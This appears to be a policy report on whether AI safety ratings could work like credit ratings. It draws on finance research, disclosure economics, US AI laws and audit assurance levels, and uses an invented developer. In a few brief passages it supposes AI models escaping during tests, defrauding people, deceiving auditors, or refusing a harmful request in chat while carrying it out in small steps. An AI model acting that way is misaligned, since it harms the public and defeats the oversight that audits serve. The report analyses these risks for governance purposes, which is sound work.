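Companies still chose when to get a loan rating, and a company planning a big purchase might have got one to help it borrow the money. Sufi checked this by finding each company's largest yearly increase in debt between 1990 and 1994. After adjusting for other influences, Sufi found that this increase averaged 8% of assets for the companies without a credit rating, compared with an increase of 18% in the year they got a loan rating. Planned purchases may still have prompted some of the ratings, but these companies had not borrowed on that scale in the earlier years.

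### Fewer acquisitions, but better ones

In *Bond Market Access and Investment*, Harford and Uysal (2012) examined how limited access to borrowing affected acquisitions by unrated American companies from 1990 to 2007. In a given year, 15.3% of rated companies bought another business or some of its assets, compared with 11.6% of unrated ones. After adjustment for size, debt, profits and other differences, a rating raised the chance of an acquisition by 5.2 percentage points.

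Here too, companies that plan to make acquisitions may be more likely to seek ratings. Harford and Uysal found that companies that had just received their first rating were 6.3 percentage points more likely to make an acquisition the next year than companies that stayed unrated. The difference remained when they matched 2,959 rated observations with unrated companies of nearly the same size in the same industry. These tests account for visible differences between companies but can't rule out that the rated companies already had undisclosed plans to expand.

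Unrated companies made better acquisitions on average, and their shares beat the market by about 2.3% around the announcement. Rated buyers' returns were about 0.8 percentage points lower after adjustment, though still not negative on average. Rated buyers also paid higher premiums. The paper's main results put the difference at 6.9%, but its introduction gives 3.3%. Harford and Uysal conclude that unrated companies can afford only their best projects, while rated companies can also afford good projects that rank lower.

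The effect of a rating was strongest among young companies and weakest among those with the highest sales. It was not statistically significant among companies with the least debt.

### Information or a new set of buyers

A credit rating can help a borrower by giving lenders new information or by satisfying a rule that lets certain investors buy only rated debt. S&P appealed to both needs when it advertised its loan ratings to investors that "need ratings or do not have large internal credit staffs".

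A rating can help a company borrow by giving lenders information or by satisfying rules that require a rating. Faulkender and Petersen can't separate these effects, because the rated companies they studied gained both at once. Sufi comes closer, since many of the new lenders knew less about the borrowers. But a loan fund may have stayed away earlier because it lacked information or because its rules required a rating. Harford and Uysal measure what companies did with the money, regardless of why lenders provided it.

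Changes to the rating scale offer a cleaner test of whether ratings themselves affect bond yields. Moody's first divided its letter grades into finer steps on 26 April 1982, as Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999) explain in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*. Two companies rated A the day before might now be rated A1 and A3, although nothing about either company had changed. Liu and his co-authors found that the yields of the downgraded bonds changed significantly.

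*Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (Tang, 2009) uses this change to show that companies with a purely mechanical downgrade borrow and invest less than those with an upgrade, pay more for their debt and grow more slowly. A similar refinement in France in 2004 gave some companies an unexpectedly good rating. *External Credit Ratings and Bank Lending* (Cahn, Girotti and Salvadè, 2018) finds that these companies got more and cheaper bank credit, especially from banks that had known less about them.

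These studies handle selection better than the others because the companies did not choose the change. But they compare rated companies with other rated companies, so they show what a better grade is worth and provide little evidence about the effect of having no rating.

Studies of rating changes can't separate the effect of the information in a rating from the effect of rules tied to it. A company that moves from Baa2 to Baa3 is one step above junk, and investors may sell its bonds because they fear that rules will soon stop them from holding them. Legal recognition can affect yields on its own. Kisgen and Strahan found that yields shifted towards a smaller agency's existing ratings once American regulators accepted them.

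Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, avoid this problem by studying 1909, when John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds. No law or investment rule referred to the grades, and Moody based them largely on publicly available data. Even so, when a bond's grade was worse than its price implied, its yield rose by 14 to 26 basis points relative to other bonds with the same grade. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for rated bonds, a sign that less-informed investors had become more willing to trade.

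Moody did not choose the bonds he rated at random. But he rated every bond of any railroad that had some good ones, so some poor bonds were rated only because of which railroad had issued them. Bernstein and his co-authors used this as an instrument, and the result held. Bad surprises had less effect on railroads with leading bankers on their boards, probably because investors already trusted those bankers to monitor the companies.

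Access to financing can also matter when there is no new information about a company. After 1989, new American rules pushed savings banks out of junk bonds, insurers cut their purchases, and Drexel Burnham Lambert, the bank that dominated the market, collapsed. Junk-rated companies found few other sources of money and cut their investment by almost as much as their new borrowing fell.

For AI developers, the 1909 result is more encouraging because it supports premise 3, that suppliers can learn something from a rating even in a market where nobody has to use it. But Moody's readers were about to risk their own money on what he graded, and a lender reading a safety rating may have much less at stake.

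### What silence means

Two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explain why a lender might assume the worst about a developer that has no safety rating.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score at no cost. Lenders at first assume that any developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing. The average of the rest is 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too, and this continues until only the worst developer hasn't published. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, nobody would need to make ratings compulsory.

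Fewer developers disclose their scores if proof is expensive. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an assessment costs as much as 10 points are worth. If lenders assign silent developers their average score, a developer with a score of t ends up with t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent along with everyone below it. The two are equal at t = 20, so the bottom fifth stay silent. If the cost rises to 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent. A lender who assumed the worst about all of them would be wrong about many decent developers.

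Unravelling also stops early if some developers can't get a rating. Suppose there are too few raters, and a quarter of developers can't find one, regardless of how safe they are. Developers with scores below about 33 can then withhold their ratings, because lenders can't distinguish them from developers that couldn't find a rater. Half of the developers without a published rating couldn't get one and have an average score of 50. The other half are withholding theirs and have an average of about 17. Lenders who understand this will treat a missing rating as a score of about 33, so no developer below that level gains by publishing. Lenders could therefore infer little from a missing rating in the first years of a rating system, and more as raters became easy to find.

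Lenders also have to notice when a firm has not disclosed a rating and draw the right conclusion. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that people overestimated the scores that other players withheld. Shoppers may make the same mistake. Alan Mathios (2000) studied American salad dressings before and after a law required labels to show the fat content. Low-fat dressings had shown it voluntarily, while most of the fattier ones had not. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that some buyers had not realized how fatty they were.

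The argument also depends on lenders caring about the information a developer withholds. A bank that expects full repayment even after a serious accident has no reason to judge a developer less creditworthy for withholding it.

In the credit market, the lack of a rating carries some information. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014) models a market in which weaker companies stay with their banks while stronger ones move to the public bond market. But an organization may also disclose less after its rating improves. When Moody's changed its scale for American municipalities in 2010, those with higher ratings as a result cut back on financial reports they were required to publish, according to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* (Gillette, Samuels and Zhou, 2020). An AI developer with a high safety rating might likewise decide it no longer needs to publish much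 about its safety work.

Some AI developers have not answered the survey behind a public safety scorecard, perhaps because their practices are weak or their lawyers advised against answering. A rater could grade developers from public evidence without their consent, as Moody graded the railroads. The grade would be less certain, but a developer couldn't avoid it by staying silent.

### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

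Unrated companies can even be safer than rated ones. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using test results from SiteAdvisor, a service that looked for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

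TRUSTe's seal was easy to get, and the company relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. An unknown site that planned to misuse visitors' email addresses had much more to gain from the seal than a well-known shop did. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau had stricter requirements, and sites that carried it were somewhat more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised.

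SiteAdvisor did not test exactly what TRUSTe certified, so a site could have kept its privacy promises and still offered a harmful download. SiteAdvisor also found no problem with about 95% of the sites with the seal. But the comparison shows how preferring rated developers could mislead a lender. If a safety rating were cheap and easy to get, the developers with the most to hide might be the first to buy one. A developer with a good reputation, like the railroads with famous bankers on their boards, would have less reason to buy one.

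### What carries over to AI developers

The credit studies measure borrowing, interest rates, investment and growth, not safety. They show that a rating helps a company raise debt, but not that it makes the company behave more safely or even take more care to repay its debts.

The results on growth may count against safety ratings. The companies Sufi studied expanded quickly after they got a rating, and those with junk-rated loans expanded the most. If a C for safety led cautious pension funds to lend to Larkfield for the first time, Larkfield could rent more compute and train a stronger model sooner. The public would gain if that money would otherwise have gone to a more careless rival, but it might lose if the rating simply brought more money into the industry.

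The studies are also mostly about debt. Every company in the American samples was already listed, so those without a credit rating could still issue shares, as Anthropic did before any of the three big agencies had published a rating for it. If shareholders and cloud providers also required a safety rating, lacking one would harm a developer much more, but the credit studies can't be used to estimate how much.

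The size of the effect can't be applied to Anthropic either. Three-quarters of the observations in Faulkender and Petersen's data were of companies worth less than $871 million, and Anthropic's market value of $1.18 trillion is more than a thousand times that. Extra debt equal to six percentage points of market value would be about $70 billion for Anthropic, but the data don't show what a rating would do for a company that large.

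The pattern of who gains probably does carry over to safety ratings. Credit ratings mattered most to young companies and to weak borrowers that lenders didn't know, and least to large companies with little debt. A small developer without a safety rating might therefore be unable to raise money, while Anthropic, with its large reserves, could go on as before. If the most capable models pose the greatest dangers, the requirement would put the least pressure on the companies that build them.

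Safety grades would also be much harder to check than credit grades, which anyone can compare with each year's defaults. Suppose five AI developers with an A each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, and five with a D each have a 1% chance. Even if those grades were exactly right, the D group would have about a 60% chance of no such accident in ten years, so a lender would probably see none in either group. Smaller incidents, such as data thefts, would provide more evidence, but they may not predict catastrophic ones.

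### Entrants, open-weight developers and developers abroad

A rating requirement tends to favour companies that are already large, because part of the cost is fixed. In Sufi's example from S&P's old price list, a company without a credit rating that borrowed $500 million paid $234,000 in first-year fees, or 4.7 basis points. A company that already had a rating and borrowed $1.5 billion paid 2.4 basis points.

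A thorough safety assessment would cost far more than that. If it cost $3 million, it would take 6% of a start-up's $50 million funding round, but the cost would be trivial for Anthropic. Large developers also have staff who write policies and keep records, so a rater who relied on documents might rate them higher than equally safe start-ups.

Exclusion is sometimes justified, because a rating should expose a borrower that has a powerful model and nobody in charge of security. It is a problem when it shuts out a start-up that works carefully but can't afford to prove it.

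One option is to require a rating only from developers that could do a lot of harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, similarly places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. A lender could use the same thresholds to exempt small developers. However, a revenue threshold also exempts a new company with a dangerous model and no customers yet.

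A provisional rating would help companies in that position. A rater could give Larkfield's newest competitor a temporary grade after a short review, on condition that it completed a full assessment within a year. The grade would have to expire, because otherwise weak developers could keep it indefinitely and hide among the newcomers, as in the example with too few raters.

A levy on large developers could subsidize assessments of small ones. Twenty assessments at $1 million each would cost $20 million, less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue. Large developers would probably resist paying for their competitors to enter the market, and somebody would have to stop them from choosing the raters.

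Web encryption is a useful precedent for making ratings free before penalizing developers without them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates that would let people and software avoid AI agents without certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without an encrypted connection. Encrypted connections need a certificate, which many small sites once found expensive or awkward to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates in 2015, and Google's Chrome browser began marking all unencrypted sites "Not secure" in 2018. By then, small sites had little reason to go without a certificate. Free safety ratings would take much longer to arrange, because a computer can issue a website certificate in seconds, while a safety assessment takes experts weeks or months.

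Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and change them. Afterwards the developer can't monitor most use or withdraw the model. A rater that gave marks for monitoring customers and blocking misuse would have to grade such a developer poorly, even if the developer had tested the model thoroughly before release. It might be fairer to give more weight to those tests and to the decision to publish. But if the model is dangerous, the grade should still reflect the lack of control, because other people face that risk however careful the developer was.

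A funding condition would also have to take effect before the developer releases the model's weights, because denying it loans or compute afterward wouldn't affect copies already in use. Open weights do make the rater's job easier in one way, since outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission.

Developers abroad may have no rater that American lenders accept. A Chinese company could hardly show its internal records to an American assessor, and its government might forbid it. If American lenders then treated the company as unsafe, they would be judging it by its nationality. A Chinese assessor could examine the company instead, but lenders would have to know whether Chinese and American ratings were equivalent. Credit ratings already have this problem, since China's domestic agencies give most bond issuers AA or better and foreign investors don't take those grades at face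 value.

Raters in different countries could test the same models by the same methods and publish the results, which would show how far their standards differ. The tests would cover the models but not the companies' security or internal rules. A developer with Chinese lenders and cloud providers might also see no reason to take part, since it could get the financing and compute it needed without a grade from anyone else.

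## Whether ratings would matter without legal force

Credit ratings influenced investors for 22 years before an American financial rule referred to them. Once rules referred to ratings, a bank or insurer had to consider a bond's rating even if it thought the rating worthless. No one has a comparable duty to consult an AI safety rating.

### How credit ratings became part of the law

In 1931, as bond prices collapsed, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises America's national banks, let banks keep a bond on their books at its purchase price if at least one agency rated it BBB or better. A bank had to write a lower-rated bond down to its market price and charge half the loss to its capital. If a bank had paid $100 for a bond that now traded at $60, a BBB rating spared it a $20 charge to capital. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as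 speculative. Over the following decades, state insurance regulators also tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds.

A rule that gives a privilege to highly rated bonds has to specify whose ratings count, or anyone could set up an agency and sell AAA ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote ratings into its capital rule for brokers. It counted only those from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", initially Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The SEC published no criteria for joining this group. It admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000.

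The law professor Frank Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that these rules had changed what the agencies sold. Originally, investors paid for information about borrowers. By the 1990s, in his view, borrowers were paying mainly for a "regulatory license", the right to sell their bonds to investors who needed a recognised rating. An agency could therefore keep its customers even if it lost its reputation for accuracy. Partnoy thought this explained how the agencies could prosper while their ratings gave investors little information that bond prices had not already shown.

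He wanted regulators to use credit spreads instead, the extra interest that investors demand on risky bonds. AI safety has no equivalent, because no market sets a daily price on the harm a developer might do to strangers.

### What recognition was worth

The SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. DBRS already rated many American companies, so investors could read its ratings before and after that date. Recognition let banks, insurers and brokers use those ratings to satisfy the rules.

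*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, 2010) compared bond yields before and after the SEC accepted DBRS ratings for regulatory use in 2003. For each notch by which DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, the company's cost of debt fell by 39 basis points. On $15 billion of debt, that would be $58.5 million a year, nearly eight times the 5-basis-point safety surcharge discussed earlier.

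Kisgen and Strahan found that DBRS's generous ratings drove the result, and that the effect was larger near the boundary between investment grade and junk. This fits a legal explanation. Suppose a rule requires two investment-grade ratings, and a company has a BBB- from Moody's, a BB+ from S&P and a BBB- from DBRS. The company's bonds would have failed the test before DBRS was recognized in February 2003 and passed it afterwards. If the effect had come partly from recognition convincing investors that DBRS was a good agency, its harsh ratings should have mattered as much as its generous ones.

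Moody's first railroad grades moved bond yields in 1909, when no rule mentioned them, so Partnoy's argument doesn't show that ratings are worthless without rules. Together, the two studies suggest that a safety rating could affect prices without a law if investors cared about safety, and that a law could make the rating matter even to investors who didn't.

### What Congress removed in 2010

After highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis, Congress tried to end the legal force of credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) gave every federal agency a year to review its rules, then required it to replace references to credit ratings with a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate.

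Since 2013 a national bank has had to decide for itself whether a bond's issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay. It may consult a credit rating but may not rely on it alone. The SEC removed credit ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2014 and from its main rule for money-market funds in 2015.

Credit ratings kept much of their influence. Section 939A binds only federal agencies, so state insurance regulators still use ratings. Bond indexes, pension funds' investment policies and private loan contracts also use them. For example, no regulator required the rating terms in Anthropic's credit facility. Even the Federal Reserve relied largely on credit ratings to decide which companies qualified when it offered to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic in 2020.

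Substitutes for ratings have also had problems. In 2009 state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital for mortgage securities and hired outside firms to estimate the losses on each one. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that the new system removed the buffer against unexpected losses, and that insurers then became much more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade.

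The continued influence of credit ratings is weak evidence that AI safety ratings could work without legal support. Lenders had used credit ratings for decades, often because rules required it, before Congress told federal agencies to stop requiring them. A new safety rating would have no track record, and lenders would not be in the habit of using it.

### Where a safety rating could enter the law

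Bank supervisors could require more capital against loans to developers with poor grades. Suppose a bank must fund $100 million of a $1 billion loan with its shareholders' money, and supervisors raise this to $150 million if the borrower has a D or no grade. If shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points more than borrowed money, the extra $50 million costs it $4 million a year. To recover that, the bank would have to charge the developer 0.4 percentage points more in interest, about the same as the effect of one rating notch in Kisgen and Strahan's study.

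Section 939A would not clearly forbid such a rule, since a safety grade is not a judgement of creditworthiness. But bank supervisors' job is to keep banks solvent, so they would have to show that unsafe developers are more likely to default. In 2025 American supervisors also stopped examining banks for reputation risk, the danger that a bank's customers will embarrass it. That would have been the easiest ground on which to object to a reckless developer.

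Insurers' capital requirements already vary with small differences in a bond's credit rating. Before adjustments for tax and diversification, a life insurer must hold about $2.2 million in capital against $100 million of bonds rated BBB- and about $4.5 million if they are rated BB, the rating that fund managers expected for Anthropic. State regulators could require extra capital for bonds whose issuer has a poor safety grade, but they too would need evidence that the grade predicts losses to the insurer.

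A securities rule could require a developer to disclose whether it has a safety rating and, if not, to explain why. This would cost little and would help investors notice when a developer says nothing about ratings. Requiring the rating itself in a prospectus is riskier, because the rater may become legally liable for it. In July 2010 Dodd-Frank exposed credit raters to that liability, and they refused to let issuers print their ratings. Prospectuses for new asset-backed bonds had to include a rating, so the market for them froze until the SEC agreed, within days, to let issuers leave it out.

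Governments can also set conditions as customers. Since November 2025 the US Defense Department has been phasing in a rule that contractors must meet one of three cybersecurity levels, with outside assessors checking many of the contractors. Each contract sets a minimum level, much as a loan could require a safety grade of at least C. A similar clause in the government's cloud contracts could require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to check the safety grades of their largest AI customers. This would also avoid the antitrust problem of a joint refusal.

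Licensing would have the widest reach, because requiring a minimum grade before a very large training run would cover even developers that own their compute. No American law requires this. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. A government could also offer incentives, such as faster building permits for data centres that meet strict security standards.

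The remaining possibility is to protect well-graded developers from some lawsuits, which California considered and then dropped.

### What American laws and proposals require

None of the main American measures requires a safety rating or makes financing or compute depend on one.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What developers must do | Effect on financing or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
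| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Have an independent audit each year from 2028 | None directly |
| California SB 813 | Law | Nothing; the state will designate qualified auditors | None |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Use an outside auditor, by their own promise | None reported |
| AUDIT AI Act | Introduced in the Senate | Disclose AI financing, governance and risks | Investors see more |
| AI Bubble Transparency Act | Introduced in the Senate | Nothing; financial firms report their exposure | Supervisors see more |

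Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, borrows much from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but adds an annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the states' shared approach, in which a developer designs and publishes its own safety practices and outsiders check whether it told the truth.

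SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

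The auditor checks compliance and gives no grade. Larkfield, the invented developer, claims to monitor all internal use of its models but monitors only 60%. An auditor would report the gap, and the state could fine Larkfield for a false statement. But Larkfield could pass if it rewrote its framework to promise only 60%, because the law sets no minimum that the framework must reach. It would have to publish the change with a justification, so a careful lender could notice.

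The fines are too small to matter much to a large company. The Senate-passed version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion of property damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the bill. Investors who lost money would have to seek compensation under other laws.

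The audit could still help a lender. A bank could treat a report of material deviations as a breach of its loan contract, without paying for an inspection or persuading the developer to accept one. Illinois would have supplied the outside evidence that premise 3 requires, and the bank would only have to be willing to use it.

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, has an office that describes it as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Under the law, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, and designation is not an endorsement of any AI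 system.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that one would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A victim would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A later draft had two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for "advanced safety", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature also dropped this two-part system, which was the closest the bill came to a grade.

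Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms concern only how each company runs itself. They include no promise about which developers to supply with compute, although Google and Nvidia supply much of the industry's compute and could have made one.

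In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an institute modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would monitor unsafe AI projects. His outline involved inspection but no published grade and no conditions on loans or compute.

Four senators introduced the AUDIT AI Act on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* that the bill would require public companies to disclose the joint ventures, special-purpose companies and other debt arrangements behind their AI spending. They would also have to publish any AI governance policy they have, state whether their board has a committee devoted to AI, and explain why if it does not. Companies with large AI exposure would have to add a standard section on risks such as dependence on a few compute providers. The bill would not require audits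 of AI systems, and most of the risks it lists are to investors, but a safety rating would fit easily alongside the disclosure about the board committee.

The AI Bubble Transparency Act, introduced in June, would have a Treasury research office collect data on how much banks, insurers and funds have invested in companies that support AI hardware and infrastructure, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). Supervisors would need such data to justify a capital charge. They could use it to estimate how much a bank could lose if the industry failed, but not to tell which developers work safely.

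### Dean Ball's certificate

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) centers on the legal protection that California dropped. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

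The developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during a test and defrauded people, and it would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would also accept ending the protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, noting that fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone. He also argues that juries would set safety standards without expertise, that victims would sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault, and that only about half the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims. He would certify whole companies rather than individual models.

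Ball has had ties to organisations with an interest in the matter. When he wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the California bill. He later advised the White House, and *Trust but Verify* lists him as working at OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection.

Lenders would probably make the certificate a condition of their loans. Suppose Larkfield has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion because a customer misused its model. Legal protection would save its owners an expected $20 million a year and reduce its lenders' risk, so a bank would have good reason to require the certificate. The bank would have the same reason even if the certifying body were incompetent, because the legal protection would be equally valid, which makes the certificate a regulatory license in Partnoy's sense.

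Ball's answer is that the commission would revoke the license of any certifier it found negligent, and all the developers that certifier had certified would lose their protection. Developers would therefore avoid certifiers known to be lax. But the commission may not dare to use this power. If one certifier covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, even if only one of them had made a mistake.

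*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a friendly online critique of Ball's scheme, argues that certifiers would have too little to lose. It proposes that they deposit capital, which they could forfeit and which could also be used to compensate victims. Developers would remain liable for harms above a threshold far below $500 million, perhaps $50 million to $70 million, and would have to carry insurance above that threshold. Certifiers would have to publish their methods and results. With these changes, insurers and lenders would still have some reason to examine a developer themselves.

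In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes nearly the opposite of Ball's scheme. He would hold developers liable even when they had taken reasonable care, and add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Investors would then have more of their own money at stake and more reason to pay for an accurate rating, whereas under Ball's scheme they would mainly want a valid one.

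When the critic asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball pointed to London's Alternative Investment Market, where private opinion controls access to capital. A company can list its shares there only if it has a nominated adviser, a private firm that vouches for it and monitors it. If the adviser resigns, the exchange suspends trading in the shares, and the company has a month to find another.

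*Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that companies listed on this market had lower returns and failed more often than comparable companies on more traditionally regulated exchanges. Riskier companies may have chosen the lighter rules, which would explain part of the difference. But a system of competing certifiers for AI would also let the riskiest developers choose lighter rules.

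### When a passing grade ends the inquiry

The best argument for giving ratings legal force is that lenders, investors and cloud providers have too little at stake to demand them on their own. A mandate would also cover developers that would never volunteer to be rated, and suppliers would avoid the antitrust risk of jointly refusing to serve a developer. But companies that use ratings only because the law requires it have the least reason to check whether those ratings are sound.

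Insurers' capital requirements depend on a bond's rating category, so two bonds in the same category require the same capital even if one is riskier. In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2015), Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found that insurers tended to buy the higher-yielding bonds within each category, which let them follow the rule while taking more risk than it was meant to allow. A bank that needed a C from its AI borrowers could similarly have a reason to choose the C-rated developer with worse security if it offered half a percentage point more interest than another C-rated developer.

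Giving ratings legal force can also make them less informative. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that must spend money to learn how good a bond is. If a high rating brings only a modest legal advantage, the agency may still find it worthwhile to investigate. If the advantage is large enough, borrowers will pay for a high rating even if it contains no information, so the agency stops investigating and gives more high ratings. A mandate strong enough to change Anthropic's behaviour might therefore also lead its rater to give high ratings without investigating.

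Lenders' relying on a grade without checking it is less of a worry when the grade is reliable. Airline passengers leave engine inspections to specialists, and flying is safer as a result. A bank that automatically refused every developer with a D would do some good if those grades were accurate. By 1931 credit raters had a record that anyone could check, but AI safety raters don't yet have one.

It would be safer to require inspections first and attach consequences to the grades later. The law could require large developers to open their records to qualified outsiders and publish the findings, but leave lenders free to decide how much weight to give them. If better-graded developers then had fewer thefts, escapes and other incidents over several years, supervisors would have grounds to write a minimum grade into their rules. The delay could be serious if a dangerous model arrives before that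 evidence is available.

Illinois has in effect taken the first of these steps. Its auditors' first reports will appear from 2028. Banks and cloud providers will be able to read them for free, and their next contracts may show whether they have read them.

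## How a safety rating would be produced

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will produce reports rather than grades. To grade a developer, a rater must also choose criteria, score the company against them, combine the scores and keep the result up to date. Public scorecards of AI developers already do most of this, though with little access to companies' private records.

### Scope and evidence

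A rater has to decide which parts of a company to examine, because a frontier developer runs much more than the model it advertises. It may have unreleased research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets.

An auditor can easily commit what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, mistaking one part for the whole. The auditor may examine only the company's safest product. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps inside a larger program. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving the model files easy to steal.

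Outsiders cannot see some important safeguards. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a half-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It leaves out what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

A rater with a contract could read an AI company's training records, test its models without their safeguards and interview its staff. The rater might do this at the company's offices or on monitored laptops to prevent leaks. The company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train its next model on the questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion.

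Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor has been able to check:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Answers from several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 (moderate) | Parts of the models' inner workings, internal records, staff from several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, deliberate concealment |
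| 3 (high) | Every model, record and decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They expected levels 3 and 4 to become feasible no earlier than 2027, and only with heavy investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

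Larkfield, the invented developer, claims to monitor all internal use of its models but covers only about 60%. A level 1 auditor would probably take the claim on trust. A level 2 auditor would compare a sample of the logs with records of how staff used the models, and would probably find the gap. If Larkfield were training a secret model on machines missing from its records, it might take a level 4 auditor to find out.

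The level measures how confident the auditor is in the grade, so a company can have a high level and a poor grade. After two years inside Larkfield, for example, an auditor could be almost certain that its safeguards were poor. A loan contract would therefore need to set a minimum for both, such as a grade of C or better from an assessment at level 2 or above. If it set only a minimum grade, Larkfield could qualify with a good grade from a three-week review.

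### Scoring promises and scoring conduct

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, scores what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored each of twelve developers' published safety policies on 65 criteria.

One criterion is whether the policy states how much risk the company will accept, for example as an amount of damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. A policy scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it takes a structured approach but leaves important gaps, and 100% if its answer is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored three of the four subject areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked that the first two had treated all the companies alike.

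Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

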